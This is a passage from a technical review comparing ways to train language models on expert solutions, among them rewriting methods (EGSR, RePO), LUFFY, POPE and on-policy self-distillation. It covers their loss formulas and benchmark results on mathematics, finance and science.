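| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 9.8 | 8.8 | 51.7 | 63.3 |

The model became no better at solving a problem in one attempt, but it solved more problems when given 128 attempts (pass@128). More varied answers can raise pass@128 partly through lucky guesses, especially on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Luck is a weaker explanation on BeyondAIME, where answers have no upper limit. GRPO on the same training problems changed pass@128 by no more than about two points on any benchmark. Ordinary fine-tuning on the expert solutions, or on explanations written from the final answer alone, made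 the model worse.

In an ablation on BeyondAIME, pass@128 was 41 percent before training, 44 percent when the loss only pulled the policy toward π_full, and 46 percent when it also pushed the policy away from π_part. The added push therefore solved two more problems out of 100. Training the policy to imitate π_part lowered the score to 38 percent, as expected if that distribution favors bad shortcuts. Mendes and colleagues also found that ordinary fine-tuning on the expanded solutions led to higher scores than the contrastive loss on the training problems, but lower scores on new ones.

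After training on the Olympiad proofs, Qwen3-8B matched its original pass@128 with about half as many tokens. The researchers cut off its expanded solutions after 256 tokens, so the model never trained on a complete one. It may have learned to start with a more direct plan instead of learning whole arguments.

The gains depended on the model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stayed at 24 percent pass@128 on BeyondAIME, and its pass@1 fell from 0.64 to 0.47 percent. A reasoning model built on Llama improved from 45 to 57 percent with a 4,096-token limit. The ICML 2026 version of the paper, *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, reports pass@128 gains of up to 31 percent.

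*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) also trains the policy toward the guided distribution, but without writing new text. It keeps the expert solution word for word, so the solution's meaning can't change, and uses the guided model's probabilities as the target at each token. If the guided model gives the expert's word "so" a probability of 0.7 and "thus" 0.25, the policy learns both probabilities instead of learning that only "so" is right.

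On four models, this raised average accuracy on new tasks by 0.6 to 1.8 points over ordinary fine-tuning. It did less to prevent forgetting. After training on tool use, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct lost 4.7 points on general benchmarks with either method, and the other three models' losses were less than a point smaller than with ordinary fine-tuning.

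## Reinforcement learning with rewritten solutions

Zhang et al. and Xia et al. both reported gains from using rewrites in reinforcement learning, whereas Liu et al. had found none in SuperRL. Both groups that reported gains gave each rewrite its own reward instead of copying the expert solution's. But they also changed several other things, so the separate rewards may not explain the gains.

### Guidance after eight failures

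Zhang and colleagues call their method Expert-Guided Self-Reformulation (EGSR). The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, first makes eight unguided attempts at a problem. If all eight earn nothing, the policy writes four solutions with the expert solution and the final answer in its prompt, and these replace four of the failed attempts. Each response in the mixed group then earns 1 point if it follows the output format and 2 points if its answer is correct.

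Zhang and colleagues chose four rewrites because earlier work suggested that GRPO learns best when about half of a group succeeds. Using four also limits the influence of each rewrite. If all four earn 3 points and the four remaining failures earn 0, the advantages are +1 and −1, compared with +2.65 for a lone success among seven failures. If one rewrite follows the format but gets the answer wrong, it earns 1 point and an advantage of −0.18, while the three correct rewrites get +1.26. With copied rewards, the wrong rewrite would get +1, the same as the correct ones.

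The condition for guidance is ambiguous. The pseudocode provides guidance only when the eight rewards sum to zero, but a wrong attempt in the right format earns 1 point. Under a literal reading, guidance would stop once the policy had learned the format, so the researchers probably counted only the points for the answer.

The table gives accuracy in percent. For the two AIME competitions, a problem counts as solved if any of eight attempts is correct. Minerva is a set of science and mathematics questions.

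| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 32.5 | 15.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.8 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 35.0 | 16.9 |
| GRPO | 72.4 | 26.7 | 16.7 | 45.0 | 18.0 |
| GRPO with injected expert solutions | 66.0 | 23.3 | 16.7 | 30.0 | 18.7 |
| EGSR, final answer only | 72.6 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 | 21.0 |
| EGSR, full solution | 79.4 | 33.3 | 30.0 | 57.5 | 24.6 |

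EGSR's lead over GRPO on MATH-500 amounts to 35 problems. On the smaller tests it amounts to two, four and five problems.

The GRPO baseline may not have trained on the same problems as EGSR. EGSR used 6,894 problems that the untrained model had solved in 10 to 90 percent of its attempts and 3,000 that it had never solved. Zhang and colleagues don't say which problems the baseline used. If it used only the 6,894, EGSR also had 44 percent more problems to learn from. The extra problems probably don't explain the gain, though, because the answer-only version trained on all 9,894 and beat GRPO by only 0.2 points on MATH-500. Sorting the problems from easy to hard also helped, raising GRPO's score from 72.4 to 75.4 percent without any expert solutions.

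EGSR scored 6.8 points higher on MATH-500 when guided by full solutions than when guided by answers alone, although both versions used the same problems and scored guided responses in the same way. Rescoring with an answer check was therefore not enough to produce most of the gain. Solutions written from the answer alone may have contained more bad reasoning, like the false formula in Zhang and colleagues' published example. They may also have reached the right answer less often, which would have left more groups without a learning signal. The paper gives no success rates for the guided attempts, so its results can't separate these explanations.

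Injecting the expert solutions directly helped more than the table shows. With 32 attempts per problem, the policy trained this way solved 93.2 percent of MATH-500, almost the same as EGSR's 93.4 and well above GRPO's 88.6. On AIME 2025, it solved 12 of 30 problems, compared with 14 for EGSR and eight for GRPO. The injected solutions apparently taught the policy to solve new problems but made it less reliable on any single attempt. Rewriting may have helped mainly by avoiding that loss of reliability.

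### A gate on the failure rate

The method of Xia and colleagues, Rephrasing Policy Optimization (RePO), adds a single rewrite to a group. It computes

γ_fail = (number of attempts with reward below δ) / G

where G is the number of attempts and δ is a reward threshold. If γ_fail is at least ρ, a minimum failure rate, the rewrite replaces the attempt with the lowest reward. Otherwise the group stays as it is. With eight attempts and a ρ of 0.75, for example, the rewrite would enter after six failures. Xia and colleagues don't report the values of δ and ρ.

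EGSR prompts the policy to develop its own reasoning, while RePO prompts it to rephrase the expert's reasoning without omitting or simplifying anything. RePO's stricter instruction should reduce semantic drift but may keep more of the expert's improbable text. RePO's prompt also forbids any mention of the reference. This prevents the policy from learning to cite a solution it won't have, but could hide steps taken from the reference without justification.

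RePO scores the rewrite again, then applies ordinary GRPO with the policy's unguided probability in the denominator of the importance ratio. Nath and colleagues found that this choice made training unstable in their experiments with hints, whereas Xia and colleagues report smooth training. The results may differ because RePO adds only one guided response per group, while the hint method adds as many guided attempts as there were unguided ones.

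In one experiment, Xia and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 11,000 knowledge questions from SuperGPQA, which covers 285 academic subjects. The expert solutions came from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 58.1 percent before training, 59.2 after training with plain GRPO and 61.8 after training with RePO. RePO's lead over GRPO is only about a dozen questions. RePO also averaged 1.3 points more than GRPO on six mathematics benchmarks, but nearly all of that came from eight more correct answers in 120 attempts at AIME 2025 problems.

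In another experiment, they trained the same model on 10,000 finance problems. Supervised fine-tuning used the same data.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinLLM-Eval | 30.0 | 39.5 | 68.1 |
| FinanceIQ | 70.3 | 71.7 | 73.6 |
| Fineva | 73.6 | 74.7 | 77.5 |
| FinEval | 74.6 | 75.1 | 77.9 |
| Finova | 55.3 | 57.8 | 58.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 75.1 | 41.7 | 69.2 |
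| AIME 2025 | 66.4 | 28.3 | 58.3 |

The model trained with RePO improved more on finance than the fine-tuned model and lost much less mathematical ability, though its AIME 2025 score still fell by eight points. Its score rose by 38 points on FinLLM-Eval but by only three or four on the other four finance tests, so training may have taught it something specific to FinLLM-Eval, such as the expected form of an answer. The table has no GRPO row, but Xia and colleagues plot FinLLM-Eval scores for both GRPO and RePO during training. RePO was slightly ahead on reasoning and calculation and further ahead on questions about facts and principles. Rewriting would plausibly help most with those questions, because a policy can't easily discover a missing fact through trial and error.

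### LUFFY: training on unrewritten solutions

LUFFY is meant to make expert solutions usable without rewriting them. In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) put one solution from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, into a group with seven of the policy's own attempts. They used only correct expert solutions, so a reward of 1 is accurate. They also did not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so an expert solution among seven failures has an advantage of 0.875 instead of 2.65.

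Setting the denominator of the importance ratio to 1 leaves the policy's own token probability π as the ratio. LUFFY replaces it with

f(π) = π / (π + 0.1)

Differentiating gives the factor that multiplies the gradient of log π for each expert token:

π · f′(π) = 0.1π / (π + 0.1)²

The table compares this factor with two simpler choices, leaving out the advantage.

| Probability of the expert's token | Supervised fine-tuning | Denominator of 1 | LUFFY |
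|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

Without the reshaping, training mostly reinforces expert tokens to which the policy already assigns high probability, and accuracy rose quickly but ended up close to that of plain reinforcement learning. The reshaping gives a token with probability 0.01 almost as much weight as one with probability 0.9. Wu, Tam and colleagues did nearly the opposite when they reduced forgetting by skipping every token with probability below 0.4.

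Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 45,000 problems. With LUFFY, the model averaged 50.1 percent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.5 for plain reinforcement learning, 44.1 for supervised fine-tuning and 48.2 for fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The 4.6-point lead over plain reinforcement learning on the same data is more relevant here than the paper's headline gain of 6.4 points, which is over an earlier published method. On three general benchmarks, LUFFY led plain reinforcement learning by only half a point.

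They also tried combining reinforcement learning with a supervised loss on the expert solutions, much as the formula for SuperRL's Variant I does. This averaged 40.1 percent, 5.4 points below plain reinforcement learning. So Variant I's failure was not unusual, and results depend heavily on how expert solutions enter the update.

Xia and colleagues got a very different result from LUFFY. They trained the same model on 18,000 problems from the same dataset, choosing those for which DeepSeek-R1's solution had 2,000 to 4,000 tokens.

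| Training | Run by | Problems | MATH-500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yan and colleagues | – | 43.6 | 19.0 |
| LUFFY | Xia and colleagues | 18,000 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| RePO | Xia and colleagues | 18,000 | 78.2 | 36.8 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | Yan and colleagues | 45,000 | 84.4 | 45.5 |
| LUFFY | Yan and colleagues | 45,000 | 87.6 | 50.1 |

RePO clearly trained more stably than LUFFY in this test. Xia and colleagues didn't run plain GRPO on the 18,000 problems, so we don't know whether rewriting improved on it. The gain over the untrained model is weak evidence that rewriting helps, because this model improves so easily. When Shao and colleagues trained the same model with correct rewards and no expert solutions, its MATH-500 score rose to 78.5 percent, about the same as RePO's. In the other paper, plain reinforcement learning reached an average of 45.5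 percent, well above RePO's, though the training sets differ.

A further test used 10,000 harder problems with expert solutions from several models. LUFFY lowered a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average mathematics score from 73.2 to 65.5 percent, while RePO left it at 73.2. Rewriting the solutions prevented the decline but did not improve the model's mathematics.

### Vocabulary mismatch as an explanation

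Xia and colleagues attribute LUFFY's collapse to a mismatch between the vocabularies of the stronger model and the policy, which split text into tokens differently. They argue that forcing one model's tokens into the other's vocabulary makes the updates inconsistent. Rewriting would avoid this because the policy generates every token itself.

This explanation is doubtful. A trainer can store the expert solution as text and let the policy's tokenizer split it, so the two models' tokens don't need to match. A different vocabulary does make it hard to compute the stronger model's probability for each of the policy's tokens, but Yan and colleagues set the denominator to 1 partly to avoid that problem.

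The experiments also count against vocabulary mismatch as the explanation. Yan and colleagues trained successfully with the same policy and the same source of expert solutions that Xia and colleagues used in the hard-mathematics test, so any vocabulary mismatch was the same. Limozin and colleagues also reran LUFFY on this model without a collapse. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report in *POPE* that they couldn't get LUFFY to train stably on hard problems with human-written solutions. Human authors have no token vocabulary, so the instability must have had another cause, possibly the distribution gap or the lack of successful attempts.

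Implementation could also explain the collapse. *MOER* (2026) attributes it to the lack of limits on the importance ratio. In its experiments, LUFFY collapsed midway through training when each batch of attempts was used for four update steps. By the later steps, the policy had moved away from the version that generated the attempts, so some ratios became very large, and nothing clipped them. (Yan and colleagues' formula does clip the ratios for the policy's own attempts, so the released code may differ from it.) The clipping limits also needed tuning. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, the policy's outputs became too uniform, but raising the upper limit to 1.24 kept their variety stable.

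Yan and colleagues took two steps per batch, generating attempts for 128 problems and updating on 64 of them at a time. Xia and colleagues report a batch size of 512 but not the number of steps. If they kept LUFFY's update size of 64, they took eight steps per batch, more than enough to cause the collapse described in *MOER*. They also ran RePO in a different codebase, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting. Running both methods in one codebase with one step per batch would help isolate it.

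### Supplying only the opening

POPE (Privileged On-Policy Exploration) avoids training on the expert's text in any form. For each hard problem, Qu and colleagues try openings of the human solution at evenly spaced lengths and keep the shortest one from which the untrained model reaches the right answer at least once. If none works, they use a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. Half of the training prompts contain only the problem, and the rest also include the opening and an instruction to finish the solution.

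The opening stays in the prompt during the update, so the importance ratio compares probabilities under the same prompt. The policy trains only on what it writes, and an answer check scores each completion. This removes the mismatch between the guided and unguided distributions, but the policy might learn to solve problems only when given an opening.

Qu and colleagues suggest that the skill transfers because reasoning models often revisit earlier steps, so guided and unguided responses share some of the same reasoning. They tested this by telling the policy not to repeat, paraphrase or refer to the opening. It then solved more problems with the opening but fewer without it. This supports one idea behind rewriting, since restating the expert's steps seems to help the policy use them unaided.

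The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems it had failed to solve in 128 attempts. The table shows accuracy on those problems and on two recent competitions, AIME and the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

| Training | Hard problems, 1 attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | HMMT 2025, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
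| Fine-tuning on human solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 24.5 |
| Fine-tuning on openings plus the model's completions | 5.1 | 24.5 | 38.1 | 30.1 |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| POPE | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |

POPE's advantage grew when Qu and colleagues added 1,000 easier problems to the training set. GRPO's single-attempt accuracy on the hard problems fell to 2.2 percent, while POPE's stayed at 14.0 percent. They attribute GRPO's drop to ray interference, in which progress on problems the policy can already solve slows progress on those it can't. They didn't test full rewrites, so their results don't show whether a solution's opening works better than a full rewrite.

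Other methods vary how much of the solution the policy sees and how they score it. Phan and colleagues start with an epoch of unguided attempts. If all attempts at a problem fail, they reveal the first part of the reference solution in the next epoch and can reveal further parts later. *ADHint* (2025) also trains on the revealed opening, setting the denominator to 1 for those tokens. Its advantage estimates account for how difficult the problem is with and without guidance, because pooling the two kinds of attempts would make the unguided ones look worse than they are. *When All Rollouts Fail* (2026) uses the expert solution to steer the policy's token choices, while a constraint keeps the text close to the policy's own distribution.

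### Correcting the ratio and checking the steps

Experiments with Guide, the hint-based method of Nath and colleagues, give the best evidence on when to use guidance. Both Guide and the GRPO baseline trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset. Guide averaged 51.0 percent on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for GRPO and 38.4 before training. With a limit of 8,000 tokens per response, Guide's lead over GRPO was only 0.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter model but 3.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter one.

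They then varied when the policy received hints. Giving hints once at least three-quarters of the attempts had failed produced an average of 50.5 percent, almost as good as waiting for all of them to fail. Giving hints on every attempt left the policy no practice without them and cut the average to 41.0 percent, barely better than no training. An answer check scored every response in all three versions, so copied rewards did not cause the drop.

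Newer methods treat the ratio in several ways, often because they train on different text. *R³L* (2026) has a model retry a failed task from the step where it went wrong, with written guidance, and then trains on the successful retry without that guidance in the context. *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) trains on unrewritten solutions and divides by the stronger model's token probabilities, which is possible only when the trainer can compute them. It then gives extra weight to the tokens that the policy underestimates most. *MAG* (2026), which trains agents to use websites, can't obtain the stronger model's probabilities, so it divides by the policy's own. Ten earlier attempts with plain GRPO had produced no lasting gain because the agent never succeeded at most tasks, so *MAG* includes up to two expert recordings in each group. Direct injection may be easier to justify when the policy has almost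 no successes to learn from.

Checks on the reasoning are less common. The closest example is *Scaling Trajectories for Complex Tasks through Recursive Self-Rewrite* (2026), though the model rewrites its own successful work instead of an expert's. It turns a successful run into a plan. The same model then acts as a critic, which sees only the task and the plan and rejects plans that leak the answer. Next, the model carries out the task again with the plan as private guidance. It flags any value in the new run that it couldn't have derived from the task or its surroundings, and the researchers discard those runs.

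A search for leaked values should catch a rewrite that uses the expert's answer without working it out, but it doesn't fully check each step. It would not flag the false rule in the earlier quadratic example, because every number in that rewrite follows from numbers in the problem.

### How the methods differ

The table compares these methods with the failed attempt in SuperRL. "Own" means a check scores the response itself. All results are percentages.

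| Method | What the policy sees | When it gets guidance | Reward | Denominator of the ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperRL, Variant II | Problem and expert solution | Apparently on every problem | Copied from the expert | None | No gain |
| EGSR | Problem, expert solution and answer | After eight failures | Own format and answer | Guided probability | MATH-500: 79.4, against 72.4 for GRPO |
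| RePO | Problem and expert solution | When enough attempts fail | Own answer | Unguided probability | GPQA: 61.8, against 59.2 for GRPO |
| Guide | Problem and hints | After every attempt fails | Own answer | Guided probability | Seven benchmarks: 51.0, against 49.3 for GRPO |
| LUFFY | Problem only, with an expert solution added to the group | Not applicable | Own answer, always correct for the expert solution | 1, then reshaped | Six benchmarks: 50.1, against 45.5 for plain reinforcement learning |
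| POPE | Problem and opening of the solution | On half of the prompts | Own answer | Probability under the same prompt | Hard training problems, 16 attempts: 42.5, against 32.9 for GRPO |

Rescoring is only one of several differences between Variant II and the successful methods. EGSR and RePO use rewrites only on problems where the policy struggles, but Variant II's formula has no such condition. Guide's results show that overusing guidance can ruin training even when every reward comes from the response itself. But Variant II kept its unguided attempts, so the effect there may have been smaller.

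EGSR and RePO also differ from Variant II in their update rule. They place rewrites in the GRPO group, where a wrong rewrite can receive a negative advantage. Variant II uses a separate term for rewrites, which could never make a wrong one less likely, even with rescored rewards. EGSR's formula averages the rewrites and the remaining attempts separately, which doubles the weight of each response in a guided group. Part of EGSR's gain could come from this extra emphasis on hard problems.

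Model size and response length are also confounded with the reward. EGSR used a 7-billion-parameter model and allowed 4,096 tokens per response, while Liu and colleagues mostly used a much smaller model and a tighter length limit. A larger model with a higher token limit would probably rewrite solutions more faithfully, and copied rewards would then do less harm.

None of these studies compared copied rewards with rescored ones by training a policy on the same rewrites under each. The closest test is the simulation by Phan and colleagues, where accuracy collapsed once the policy also trained on wrong guided responses. But those errors came from a faulty reference solution, not from restating a correct one.

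## Scoring the model's own attempts with the expert solution

Rewriting can introduce errors because the policy has to write a new solution. In 2026, several groups removed this step, so they didn't have to check a rewrite or copy a reward to it. In on-policy self-distillation, the policy attempts the problem without seeing the expert solution. A second copy of the model, with the expert solution in its prompt, computes its own probabilities for each next token in the attempt. Training then moves the policy's probabilities toward those of this guided copy.

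### The loss at each token

The policy first samples an attempt y from π(y | x). At token t, the policy and the guided copy π_g both assign a probability to every possible next token v, given the same earlier text y_<t. The loss at that position is the KL divergence

ℓ_t = Σ_v π_g(v | x, y*, y_<t) · log[π_g(v | x, y*, y_<t) / π(v | x, y_<t)]

and the loss for the attempt is the average of ℓ_t over its tokens. Training changes only the policy and treats the guided copy's probabilities as fixed targets.

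For example, the policy might write about the $80 jacket: "The price drops to $60. Ten percent of 80 is 8." The table tracks two tokens of this attempt, assuming each has only one alternative.

| Token written | Alternative | Policy's probabilities | Guided copy's probabilities | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drops | falls | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 60 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.79 |

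The update changes each token's raw score in proportion to the difference between the two probabilities. It raises "60" by 0.6 and lowers "80" by 0.6, but moves "drops" and "falls" by only 0.1. Unlike GRPO, this method can identify which token is wrong, and it still provides a signal when every attempt fails.

The guided copy's targets are the same kind of probabilities it would use to sample a rewrite, but it computes them on text the policy wrote. Semantic drift can't appear in the training text, though the guided copy can still give a wrong or unhelpful token a high probability.

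### Results on competition mathematics

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie et al., ICML 2026) trained three Qwen3 models this way on problems from OpenThoughts, a public collection of worked solutions. The policy wrote one attempt of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while the GRPO baseline wrote eight of up to 16,000 tokens each. The guided copy kept the original weights throughout. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

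| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 61.2 | 61.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.8 | 58.6 | 59.8 |
| GRPO, peak | 37.7 | 62.7 | 64.0 |
| Self-distillation, peak | 43.4 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| Self-distillation, after 100 updates | 42.5 | 61.4 | 63.4 |

The peak scores come from checkpoints chosen by their performance on the test problems, which inflates the scores for both methods. After a fixed 100 updates, self-distillation beat GRPO's peak only on the smallest model. Its lower compute use is a clearer advantage, although training for longer could make performance collapse.

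The guided copy differed from the policy mostly in style. For the smallest model, the average divergence was 0.85 for words such as "wait", "maybe" and "so", compared with 0.14 for mathematical words and symbols. Zhao, Xie and colleagues therefore capped how much any one vocabulary entry could add to the loss.

Idan Shenfeld and colleagues' SDFT is a similar method for learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. It is different from Yang and colleagues' rewriting method, which is also called SDFT.

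### What the expert solution contributes

Qwen3 has a thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Zhao, Xie and colleagues turned this mode off for the policy's attempts and on for the guided copy, then tested the policy with thinking mode on. The guided copy therefore had two advantages over the policy's attempts, the expert solution and thinking mode.

Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, tested the effects of the expert solution and thinking mode separately. With Zhao, Xie and colleagues' setup, average accuracy across the same three model sizes rose from 53.5 to 56.2 percent. Without the expert solution, it still rose to 55.4 percent, so most of the gain came from thinking mode. When both copies used thinking mode, which left the solution as the only difference between them, accuracy fell to 50.7 percent.

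Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, likewise found that thinking mode had a much larger effect than the solution. An ideal guided copy would multiply the probability of every correct solution by the same factor, and training toward it would move the policy in the same direction as training on correct rewards. On Qwen3 models, they found that self-distillation updates were less aligned with that direction than GRPO's and often pointed away from it. One likely reason is that a real guided copy favors the particular solution in its prompt, as happens with rewrites.

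### Confidence that the policy can't justify

The guided copy is also less likely to express doubt. While solving the jacket problem, an unaided policy might write "Wait, does the second percentage apply to the new price?", which could prevent a mistake. With the solution in the prompt, the question is unnecessary and therefore less probable, so training may teach the policy to stop writing it.

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested how guidance affects a model's expressions of uncertainty. They chose 100 problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that deliberates at length, solved in one to four of eight attempts. They then varied what the model saw and counted ten words that express uncertainty, including "wait", "hmm" and "perhaps". The last column shows their counts divided by response length.

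| Guidance | Correct | Tokens | Uncertainty words | Words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its deliberation | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response written with the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution with its deliberation | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

With the full solution, the responses were much shorter and expressed less uncertainty for their length. The short form of the solution more than doubled the success rate but changed the style very little.

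Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on either 800 correct responses written without guidance or 800 written with the full solution. The guided responses are rewrites that passed an answer check, so this experiment applies directly to rewriting.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Unguided responses | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
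| Guided responses | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

Accuracy fell sharply even though every guided response had the correct answer, so rescoring with an answer check couldn't have prevented the drop. The guided responses were also about a sixth as long, so the model may have learned to stop reasoning too early. This comparison can't separate the effect of lost uncertainty from that of shorter reasoning.

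An earlier paper led by Kim, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), fine-tuned models on 800 of their own correct responses with expressions of uncertainty suppressed. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 13.3 to 6.7 percent for one model and from 16.7 to 3.3 percent for another. This supports the explanation, but the drops are only two and four problems.

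Kim and colleagues also penalized the ten uncertainty words during GRPO, even in correct attempts. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with self-distillation. This is the most direct evidence that losing these words contributes to the harm. Penalizing ten equally common words that don't express doubt would be a useful control.

### Losses on unfamiliar problems

For token-level training, Kim and colleagues used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method by Jonas Hübotter and colleagues. Its guided copy usually receives one of the policy's successful attempts or feedback such as an error message. With a full solution as guidance, the DeepSeek model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40 percent, while GRPO raised it from 54.7 to 56.0 percent. The drop was smaller when the guidance left out the solution's deliberation.

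The guided copy's probabilities differed from the policy's especially at expressions of doubt. At the token "Hmm", its divergence from the policy was up to 6.8 times the average. This may explain how a solution can change the policy's behavior while barely changing most of the guided copy's probabilities.

Letting the guided copy slowly follow the policy made the losses worse. As the policy grew more confident, so did the guided copy, which then made the policy even more confident. Liu and colleagues suspected a similar feedback loop in SuperRL, but they were concerned about faulty reasoning rather than excessive confidence.

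The damage depended on how varied the problems were. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 128 problems or fewer, SDPO quickly raised its training score and made its responses up to eight times shorter. But accuracy on AIME 2024 fell below the original model's, and it fell further when there were fewer training problems. A confident style may work well on familiar problems, which require less checking.

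Adhinarta and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming. SDPO's published gains on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, came from training and testing on the same problems. When they kept half of the problems for testing, GRPO improved three models' scores on that half by 2.6 to 4.9 points, while SDPO lowered them by 0.5 to 9.9 points.

Responses can get longer even when the model expresses less uncertainty. Li, Xue and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with thinking mode off for both copies, and the share of its responses containing "wait" fell from 31.6 to 18.2 percent. Averaged over the three model sizes, the same training more than doubled response length and slightly lowered accuracy. When both copies used thinking mode, responses became 18 percent longer and accuracy fell. So shorter reasoning can't explain every failure of self-distillation.

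### The policy's own successes as guidance

One response is to replace the outside solution with one of the policy's own correct attempts. *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (Li, Hong and Lan, 2026) samples eight attempts and gives the guided copy one that succeeded, along with the final answer. If no other attempt in the group succeeded, the guided copy gets only the answer.

Their appendix compares this with Shenfeld and colleagues' SDFT, using worked solutions from the training data as guidance. The table gives accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

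| Method and guidance | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, none | 78.4 | 24.5 | 21.6 |
| Self-distillation, final answer | 80.9 | 27.3 | 24.4 |
| SDFT, outside solution | 80.6 | 26.4 | 23.5 |
| Self-distillation, own success and final answer | 83.6 | 31.4 | 28.1 |

The policy's own successes guided it better than outside solutions, which worked no better than the final answer alone. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues' policy gained much more from rewriting full solutions than from working toward the answer alone. A rewrite can follow the expert's method from the start, whereas a token-level score applies to an attempt that may already have taken another route.

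Li, Hong and Lan offer a related explanation. A failed attempt and a successful one shared a median of 58 opening tokens, but 87 percent of the outside solutions shared none with the failed attempt. When two attempts begin identically, the guided copy mostly agrees with the policy until the attempts diverge, then strongly favors the successful continuation. About 55 percent of the training signal fell within eight tokens of that point.

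But the point where the attempts first differ may not be where the first mistake occurs. On easy problems, the attempts typically diverged after only 28 tokens, when the policy may still have been restating the question, so some of the signal may reflect harmless differences in wording.

The method also has little to offer on the problems for which trainers most need rewrites. If the policy succeeds with probability p and writes G attempts, the share of attempts that fail and have a successful one to learn from is

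f = (1 − p) · (1 − (1 − p)^(G−1))

With eight attempts, this is 33 percent when the success rate is 6 percent, but only 0.7 percent when the success rate is 0.1 percent.

Using the policy's own successes doesn't guarantee that training will generalize either. In Adhinarta and colleagues' programming experiments, SDPO used successful attempts too, and it lowered accuracy on new problems. Li, Hong and Lan found gains on new problems, but they trained on about 113,000 problems, far more than LiveCodeBench contains.

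### Starting from the first error

Token-level scoring also changes parts of an attempt that were already sound. *Beyond Imitation* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 5 to find the first wrong sentence in failed science answers. With SDPO, the average divergence per token was higher before the wrong sentence than in it (0.98 versus 0.89 in biology and 0.91 versus 0.76 in physics).

Their method, Reflective On-policy Self-Distillation (ROSD), tries to avoid training on the sound part of a failed attempt. The model compares the attempt with the shortest successful one, quotes the first wrong sentence and explains how to correct it. The guided copy then receives this explanation instead of the full solution. The loss covers the attempt from the wrong sentence onward, or the whole attempt if the quote doesn't match the text.

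The table gives average accuracy on four science datasets and one dataset on using software tools. The last two rows each show ROSD with one part removed.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 69.9 | 72.0 | 52.7 |
| SDPO | 67.0 | 72.5 | 50.3 |
| ROSD | 72.8 | 73.5 | 53.4 |
| Full solution instead of explanation | 67.6 | 70.5 | 51.0 |
| Loss on the whole attempt | 69.7 | 72.3 | 52.3 |

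Both parts helped, but replacing the full solution with an explanation helped more than limiting where the loss applied. The margins over GRPO on the last two models are small, and four of the five test sets have fewer than 100 questions.

The explanation can contain spurious reasoning. In one published example, a model had to choose the fitness of a mutated protein from four values and picked 0.0 instead of 0.008. According to the explanation, such a protein can retain some function, so the answer must be 0.008. But that reasoning doesn't rule out 0.691, another option. The model had the correct answer in its prompt when it wrote the explanation and appears to have justified it afterwards, so bad reasoning can enter the guidance even when nobody trains on a rewritten solution.

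ROSD also reduced SDPO's losses on unfamiliar subjects, but it still did worse than GRPO. Zhao, Ma and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on each of the five datasets, then tested them on the other four and on AIME 2024. ROSD beat SDPO in all ten comparisons but trailed GRPO in every one, by 1.2 to 7.4 points. The researchers switched thinking mode off, so these tests don't show whether ROSD preserves long deliberation.

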